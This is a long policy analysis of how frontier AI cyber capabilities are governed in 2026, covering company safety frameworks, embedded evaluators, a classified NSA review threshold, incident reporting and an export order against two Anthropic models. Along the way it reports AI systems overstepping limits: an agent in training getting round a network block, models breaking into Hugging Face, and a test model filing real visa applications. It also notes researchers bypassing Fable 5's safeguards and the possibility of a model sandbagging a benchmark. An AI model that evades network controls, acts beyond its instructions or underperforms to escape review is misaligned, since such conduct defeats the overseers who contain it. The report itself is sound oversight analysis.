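After the advisory group made its recommendation, OpenAI's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient, and the company began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. The framework's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it gives no number for what counts as sufficient. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticized the 2025 text, describing it as clearer than its predecessor but not "much of a commitment".

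Ordinary users got a version of Astra that blocks most offensive work. OpenAI reserved the advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. Defenders use proof-of-concept exploits to check whether a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write one under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Even with that access, it completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests, many of which go beyond what the programme is meant to allow.

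Individuals can apply by verifying their identity, so the programme is designed to become much broader than Project Glasswing, where Anthropic chose the organisations. The protection depends on how well OpenAI vets people and keeps attackers from taking over their accounts. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

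### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It said this was a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required, which are meant to contain a model that acts against its developer's or users' intentions. The allegation had legal weight because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

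OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction). GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and the company's experts and Safety Advisory Group agreed. A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

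The framework's text partly supports each side, but its plain wording favours the Midas Project. In the list of safeguards for High cyber models, the requirement for protection against misalignment applies to "large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. Long-range autonomy appears only in the description of the risk next to it. Elsewhere, the framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards for any model at High or Critical in any tracked category, again without a condition, but it lists this under "potential" responses.

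OpenAI's defence also depends on long-range autonomy. The framework lists this as a research category, for risks that may need more study before they can be measured rigorously. A developer that requires a safeguard only when a model has a hard-to-measure capability has a lot of room to decide that the safeguard is unnecessary.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's approach and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. If courts decide that SB 53 covers only the newer document, a breach of the older one might have no legal consequences.

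### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened that pledge. Anthropic would now delay development only while it believed it had a "significant lead" over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

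This reasoning is plausible, but the condition removes the duty to pause in a close race, when a developer is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is ahead. OpenAI's framework has had a comparable exception since 2025, with tighter conditions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection, so a narrow lead alone would not be enough. It must also announce the change, conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

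Anthropic's change mattered less for cyber risks than it might seem, because the previous version of its policy had not assigned a risk level to cyber capabilities. No rule forced the company to restrict Mythos Preview six weeks after the change or, later in the year, to delay the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site that draws on TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic said the delay had nothing to do with security incidents.

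### Why a company should not judge itself, and why it might have to

Under all of these policies, the same company writes the rule, judges the test results and loses out if they are bad. OpenAI's chief executive or another leader appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group. The board can reverse those decisions, and its safety committee can demand reports, but the board is part of the organisation whose product is being judged. OpenAI commits to outside evaluation only when it thinks a model warrants it and suitable evaluators are available. Anyone at the company who wants a borderline model to pass can push for that at many points in the process.

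The company doesn't always give in. In September an agent in training got around a network block by using a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by IT之家, a Chinese technology site. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

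These costly decisions are evidence against the view that company frameworks are only for show. The Critical label is weaker evidence because it advertises how powerful a model is, and OpenAI published Astra's label together with its conclusion that the model was safe to release.

Companies can reply that only they have the necessary expertise, access and speed. OpenAI had to retire two of its own cyber tests because its models had become too good for them, and a government office would have to replace its tests just as quickly. Testers who can see a model's reasoning may find problems that others miss, as the search for ways around Astra's safeguards suggests. Some decisions also can't wait for an outsider. OpenAI has built a control system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

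Speed is a good argument for letting the company handle emergencies, but a weaker one for letting it decide on releases. OpenAI released Astra almost four weeks after its first warning, and an independent reviewer could have worked alongside its staff during that time. Companies can also give evaluators access, and evaluators can hire experts. A company's advantages justify giving it a large part in the testing, but they don't show that it should make the final decision.

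In December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing training without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. They did not say how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would play.

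They also proposed basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that labs' figures are hard to compare and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom notes that the company's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Like training compute, perplexity is only a proxy for hacking ability.

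### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, use an external auditor and give a board committee responsibility for oversight, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amazon and Microsoft, which have their own cyber thresholds, were not among the signatories.

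A signatory that ignored its auditor would therefore break a promise but not legally breach the accord. Other laws might still apply. For example, if a company falsely told customers that an auditor had approved its safeguards, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive. Declining to act on an auditor's criticism would be much harder to punish.

Anthropic had already committed to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a developer with access to its systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In November OpenAI named its first four evaluators and linked the programme to its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

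| Evaluator | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training |
| Goodfire | Models' behaviour during training, for debugging and alignment |

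Depending on their work, the evaluators can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the researchers responsible. This access goes well beyond outside testing of a finished product, and could reveal whether a safeguard that OpenAI describes works. But the first assignments cover only whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they did not, not whether OpenAI classified a model's cyber capability correctly. An evaluator might conclude that Astra's monitoring was excellent without examining whether the model belonged at High or Critical.

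### Who chooses, pays and overrules an auditor

Financial auditing shows how a paid examiner can have some independence. A company listed on a US stock exchange pays its own auditor, but a committee of independent directors must hire the auditor, set its fee and oversee its work. A separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, registers and inspects audit firms. Congress introduced both protections in 2002, after Enron and other companies collapsed even though auditors had approved their accounts. The company also needs an audit report to file its annual accounts, so an auditor can cause it serious trouble by refusing to sign.

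OpenAI chose its four evaluators and can decide whether to renew the arrangements, so even unpaid evaluators have a reason to avoid antagonising the company. METR, for example, has a policy of not taking payment from developers for its evaluations, but it cannot study an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Its work is therefore useful for improving models, but is closer to consulting than auditing.

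Evaluators cannot stop a launch, but they can publish criticism, and a company would find it hard to ignore a damning report just before a launch. In OpenAI's framework, outside experts advise the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the leadership. If Apollo Research decided that a model was dangerous and the chief executive disagreed, the chief executive's view would prevail unless the board intervened.

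OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, suggests a way to give an evaluator more power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear regulators rely on such arguments. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, though it regards a full safety case as something to work towards. If a run could not continue until an outside reviewer had accepted the case, the reviewer would have something close to an auditor's power to refuse to sign. In the process OpenAI described in November, a model must pass a safety review at each stage, but the company runs the reviews itself.

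A public registry of auditors would solve a smaller problem by making it harder for developers to hire an unknown firm to approve their work. California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state before carrying out audits required by state law, and that the public be able to report auditors' misconduct. Auditors would then have a reputation to protect. But a developer that still chose and paid its auditor could look for the most lenient one on the list. To prevent this, a state could assign auditors itself or charge developers a levy to pay for them.

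Courts offer a stronger check, but they usually act late. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Unlike the four evaluators, Bonta can ask a judge to penalise the company and order it to hand over internal documents. He filed the case about four months after the breach and two months after Astra's release.

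## The classified threshold and voluntary review in the United States

The US government has a procedure for AI models with dangerous cyber abilities, but the threshold is secret and developers choose whether to take part. President Trump created the procedure on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). An executive order lets the president direct federal agencies to test AI models, but it can impose new duties on private companies only if the Constitution or Congress has given the president that power.

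Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), prominent technology executives had objected to that version, and Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Politico described that draft as asking developers for access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release, while the signed order asks for up to 30. An early draft would reportedly have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

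### What the order provides

Section 3(a) gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see how the NSA judged its model.

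The order is less clear about who applies the threshold than about who sets it. Read literally, it has the NSA director only set the threshold, because the sentence that gives the director "such a determination" follows one about where the threshold should be. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, think the director also decides whether each model crosses the threshold, as does the law firm Ropes & Gray. The drafters probably meant this, since the order names nobody else to decide.

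Under the voluntary framework described in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

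Section 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because Congress can still create a licence and agencies keep their powers under other laws, including the export law that the government used against Anthropic that summer.

Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under the order, although it might be able to enforce a separate confidentiality agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that agencies must carry out the order with existing appropriations and that it is unclear what resources they will have for the benchmark.

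### From inquiry to release

A model that went through every stage would take the following path. The developer can decline at each one.

| Stage | What the order provides | How the developer may decline |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | The developer can ask whether its model is covered | Not ask |
| Testing | Agencies run the classified benchmark and the NSA director decides | Withhold the model |
| Government access | Agencies can use a covered model for up to 30 days | Refuse, or offer fewer days |
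| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them together | Choose them alone |
| Findings | Nothing about how the developer must respond | Ignore them |
| Release | No licence or approval | Release at any time, even during the review |

The 30-day review period comes before release to trusted partners, though many summaries of the order confuse this with public release. A period tied to public release would never have begun for Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic did not plan to release it publicly. The partners in Project Glasswing got the model on 7 April, so a full 30-day review would have started on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic began using an early version internally.

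Rosen and O'Brien's commentary urges the NSA to consider models that companies never intend to release. But at a meeting on 4 August, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Testing a nearly finished model gives a more accurate measurement of the released model's abilities, because later training can change them. But by then the developer may have used earlier versions internally for weeks or months, and it has less time to fix whatever the government finds.

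Whether 30 days is long enough depends on what officials want to do in that time. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out that outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time that companies allow them. The government also wants to use the model for defence during the review. Yet every extra day delays access for the hospitals, banks and utilities that are supposed to benefit. If the defenders' lead is only six months, a 30-day review uses up a sixth of it.

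The order sets no penalty for refusing to take part, but companies have other reasons to cooperate. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suspects developers accepted informal reviews that summer because resisting would have been worse for them. The government buys their products, and it had shown with Anthropic that it could label a company a supply chain risk. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that officials could use the selection of trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Ropes & Gray expects a voluntary review may become a standard of care. If most large developers submit their models, a customer or a court may ask why another did not.

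These pressures are weakest on the developers least likely to participate. A Chinese or European developer may be unwilling, or legally unable, to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to participate or the criteria are too narrow.

### What existed by August

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline", as quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In the quoted statement, the official did not mention the classified benchmark, which the order required by the same date. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft of the framework.

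Officials went through the framework with companies at the 4 August meeting. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those with access to the details. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026), so they have had to rely largely on memory.

Outsiders know about the contents from people who described the meetings to Axios. Reviewers keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge. A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". The framework excludes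 open models, although The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* later reported that the administration was considering including them.

This definition does not match the order, which refers only to a measured level of cyber ability. An open-weight model, or a closed model that is no longer state of the art, could be well above the NSA's threshold and still escape review. One of Axios' sources said in September that the government was telling companies they would know when they had made a frontier model. That guidance may work for OpenAI, but it is little help to a smaller company whose model is unusually good at hacking and mediocre at everything else.

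The White House has kept the framework private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on 4 August that only participating companies would get the details, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Officials also told companies that they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). By 10 September there was still no publication date, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

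A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups opposed the secrecy and asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, sent its own letter. The dispute had reached the courts by 3 September, when *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on a suit against federal agencies and on criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy.

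GPT-6 Astra is the only model publicly known to have gone to the government for review since August. Altman said OpenAI had submitted it and called the process "productive". He mentioned working with "the safety institutes" in the United States and Britain, so he may have been describing tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, as well as review under the new framework. If OpenAI submitted Astra only after its first public warning on 7 August, the government had at most 27 days before the release began.

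Nobody has published whether the NSA classified Astra as a covered frontier model. Other models may have gone through the process unannounced, since neither the companies nor the administration must disclose results or even participation, according to CBS News. Before the framework existed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a two-week rollout limited to approved organisations. De Mooy complains that nobody published the criteria for choosing them.

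### Whether the threshold should be secret

There are good reasons to classify the test. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to score higher without making it better at hacking, or to fail so that it avoids review. Publishing the tasks could also expose unpatched vulnerabilities or reveal which attacks the NSA worries about most.

The reasons for classifying the benchmark do not explain why the government should hide the rest of the framework. Knowing whom to contact, how the government protects a model's weights or how it chooses trusted partners would not help anyone cheat on the benchmark. The order does not classify the framework. The White House official who announced the framework's completion did not claim that it did, but said that unclassified material need not go to everyone. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that generally favours light regulation,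 accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees none for hiding how the programme works.

Semafor's *View*, a commentary, offers a more sympathetic account, arguing that the government has no reliable way to certify a model as safe and that the reviews are really meant to give it early knowledge of what is coming, including new means of attack. A government would reasonably want to keep that knowledge to itself, but officials could still publish the rules while classifying everything they learn from a model. Defenders of secrecy also point out that the framework will change as the technology does, but agencies regularly publish rules that they later revise.

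Publishing the threshold itself is harder. De Mooy compares it with export controls, under which the government has long published limits such as the length of an encryption key while keeping its assessment methods secret. An exporter can count the bits in a key, but hacking ability has no simple measure. If the government published "60% on the NSA benchmark" without the benchmark, no company would know whether its model crossed the threshold.

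De Mooy proposes a public screen, based on computing power or capability, that would come before the classified tests. The screen could be crude, since it would only tell a developer when to contact the government. It might flag any model that completes a simulated takeover of a company network even once. Developers could run such a test themselves without learning anything about the NSA's tasks. Some harmless models would be flagged, but while the review remains voluntary, a false alarm would mean little more than an inquiry for the developer.

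Without a public screen, the companies that attended the August meeting have an advantage over those that did not. Semafor reported concerns in the industry that firms left out of the briefing may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. The advantage is small while the review is optional, but it would grow if government buyers or insurers began to expect companies to take part. When a company releases a powerful model, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA found it acceptable or dangerous, or never saw it. If the NSA misjudges a model, voters and members of Congress may have no way of finding out.

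### The NSA as rule-maker and judge

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the relevant expertise to catch errors.

The Federal Aviation Administration also combines the two roles, but it publishes its standards and invites comments on changes, and manufacturers can challenge its decisions in court. The NSA's threshold has none of these protections, so an independent examiner would be more valuable there than in aviation.

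The NSA both breaks into foreign systems and defends American ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws is useful for both missions. An intelligence officer may want to keep secret a flaw that a hospital would want fixed. The order partly addresses this conflict by directing the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate with industry on finding and fixing flaws. When the Congressional Research Service wrote about the clearinghouse in July, the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for it for fiscal year 2027.

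Some lawmakers would prefer a civilian reviewer. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to that effect, told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's CAISI. It already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May it signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Under section 3 of the order, however, the Commerce Department is only one of the bodies that the lead agencies must consult.

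By autumn CAISI was poorly placed to take on more work. It had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Commerce Department had hired and fired one director within days in April. The next resigned after a few months, leaving the head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to fill in.

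CAISI had also stopped publishing its reports on how models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It did help write guidance on AI incidents that appeared in October, but the public cannot learn from such guidance what the centre found when it tested a particular model.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress inconvenient findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre attention and money. Both could happen, and the centre is badly placed to resist pressure without a permanent director. The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors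 by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn had already asked what role that would leave for government testing.

### Research centres as outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the government keep the final decision but that the Defense Department designate federally funded research and development centres to assess the models. Universities or non-profits run these centres under long-term government contracts. The proposal mentions centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University, all with experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict work for outsiders, so they don't depend on money from AI developers and gain nothing if a model falls below the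 threshold.

The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme through which cloud providers get security approval to serve federal agencies. Outside assessors examine the provider, and government officials decide whether to approve it. The proposal would avoid one weakness of FedRAMP, which is that cloud providers normally hire and pay their own assessors.

The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. A water company could then check whether it qualified, and officials would find it harder to favour a friendly company or exclude a critic, which was Londoño's worry. Overly rigid criteria might shut out an unusual but useful defender, such as a volunteer who maintains widely used software, so officials would need some power to make exceptions.

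An additional examiner would take time and money. The Federation of American Scientists considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. It is probably right about the facilities, but time is the bigger concern. FedRAMP approvals have often taken many months and the order allows at most 30 days, so the assessors would have to work at the same time as the NSA instead of before it. That would give more people access to an unreleased model, and the Congressional Research Service already warns that sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

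The assessors would also be less independent than they look, because all four of the named centres work under Defense Department sponsorship and the NSA is part of that department. The Institute for Defense Analyses centre on the list does much of its research for the NSA. The assessors could catch technical mistakes, but they may be reluctant to say their sponsor set the threshold in the wrong place. The Energy Department's national laboratories would be further removed from the NSA. Christopher Covino of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends them for testing AI on industrial control systems.

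Even a perfect assessor would see only the models that developers submitted, and no developer would have to act on its findings. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal is worth adopting because it would make the classification more accurate, but the refusals listed in the table above would all remain possible.

### Reporting what goes wrong

When a developer skips the review, the government may first learn of a dangerous model from an incident. Axios found in September that the framework had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, even though OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. Congress had not passed a law defining an incident or specifying who should report and investigate one.

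In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form and found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The State Department processed none of the applications. Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately.

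No federal statute seems to have backed that "must". The task force's charter includes the question of whether the law should require companies to notify the government of breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group, which has 120 days to report to Trump. It gave Emil Michael, a vice chair of the group and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the job of designing a reporting process.

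On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's rules or security measures. The Hugging Face breach would count. But an action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so the attacker's use of Claude to map Mexican government networks would not count. A test result above the NSA's threshold would not count either, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

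Reports from victims could fill part of this gap. CNA reported that on 12 November the task force discussed ways to encourage infrastructure operators to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, and that Michael described progress on national reporting standards for developers. Companies that share such information already have some legal protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but that law was due to expire in December.

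## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

President Trump's order of 2 June left agencies' powers under other laws intact. Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export control powers to take two of Anthropic's AI models off the market. Export law normally governs what American companies may sell or send abroad, and no government had ever used it to shut down a commercial AI model. The department withdrew its demand after 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

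### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the general release, had stronger cyber safeguards, and Mythos 5 went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, cites a person close to the company as saying that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and received approval to release it.

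Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government heard about it, and accounts of what followed differ, though both could be true. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). A source familiar with Anthropic said that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

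The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

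Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical findings.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the department to lift the restrictions. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and two days later four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for his evidence and legal basis. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June.

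Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick announced on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic confirmed the withdrawal that day and restored access on 1 July.

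The stated conditions were vague. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* quotes Lutnick as writing that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" associated with the models. Anthropic gave more detail, saying it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted more ordinary coding work. It also promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fox Business found it unclear which of these changes persuaded officials. Neither side mentioned a specific penalty for breaking the promises, though Commerce could send another letter.

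### How a letter created a licence requirement

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter normally looks up its product on a public list, checks the destination and applies for a licence if the regulations require one.

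BIS can also bypass the list by sending a company a private "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about specific Chinese customers. The June letter was new in its breadth. It covered every foreign national in the world, and no previous export control had restricted access to these models.

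Lutnick cited two legal authorities. One was section 744.22 of the regulations, which requires a licence for exports that the exporter knows are intended for military-intelligence use in certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela. According to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, paragraph (b) lets BIS require a licence by letter where it sees an "unacceptable risk" that military-intelligence users in these countries will get the item, including by diversion from someone else.

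A provision about a handful of countries seems an odd basis for a worldwide ban, and according to Harvard Law Review, Lutnick never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The best defense of the ban is probably that blocking accounts only in the listed countries would achieve little, because a Russian intelligence officer could open an account through a front company in Dubai. This might justify checks on customers everywhere, but it is a much weaker reason for cutting off Anthropic's foreign researchers, whose identities the company already knew.

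The other authority was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*. The text on govinfo requires the Commerce Secretary to control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" and allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required", so Congress foresaw letters to individual companies. But under subsection (a), the government identifies a technology through a process that the President leads with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and that must include a public comment period.

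The letter from the four members of Congress, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one. That answer may be enough for section 744.22, which does not require anyone to have identified an emerging technology, but it does not explain how the two models met the statute's condition. If they did not, the order rested on section 744.22 alone.

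An export order could also apply inside the United States. Under section 734.13 of the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If Anthropic gave a Canadian engineer in San Francisco a copy of Mythos 5's weights, this would legally count as sending them to Canada.

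### Whether answering a prompt is an export

When a person types a question into Fable 5, they get text back, while the model's weights, architecture and source code stay on Anthropic's servers. Applying the order to ordinary users was lawful only if this exchange sends the model out of the country or releases its technology to the user.

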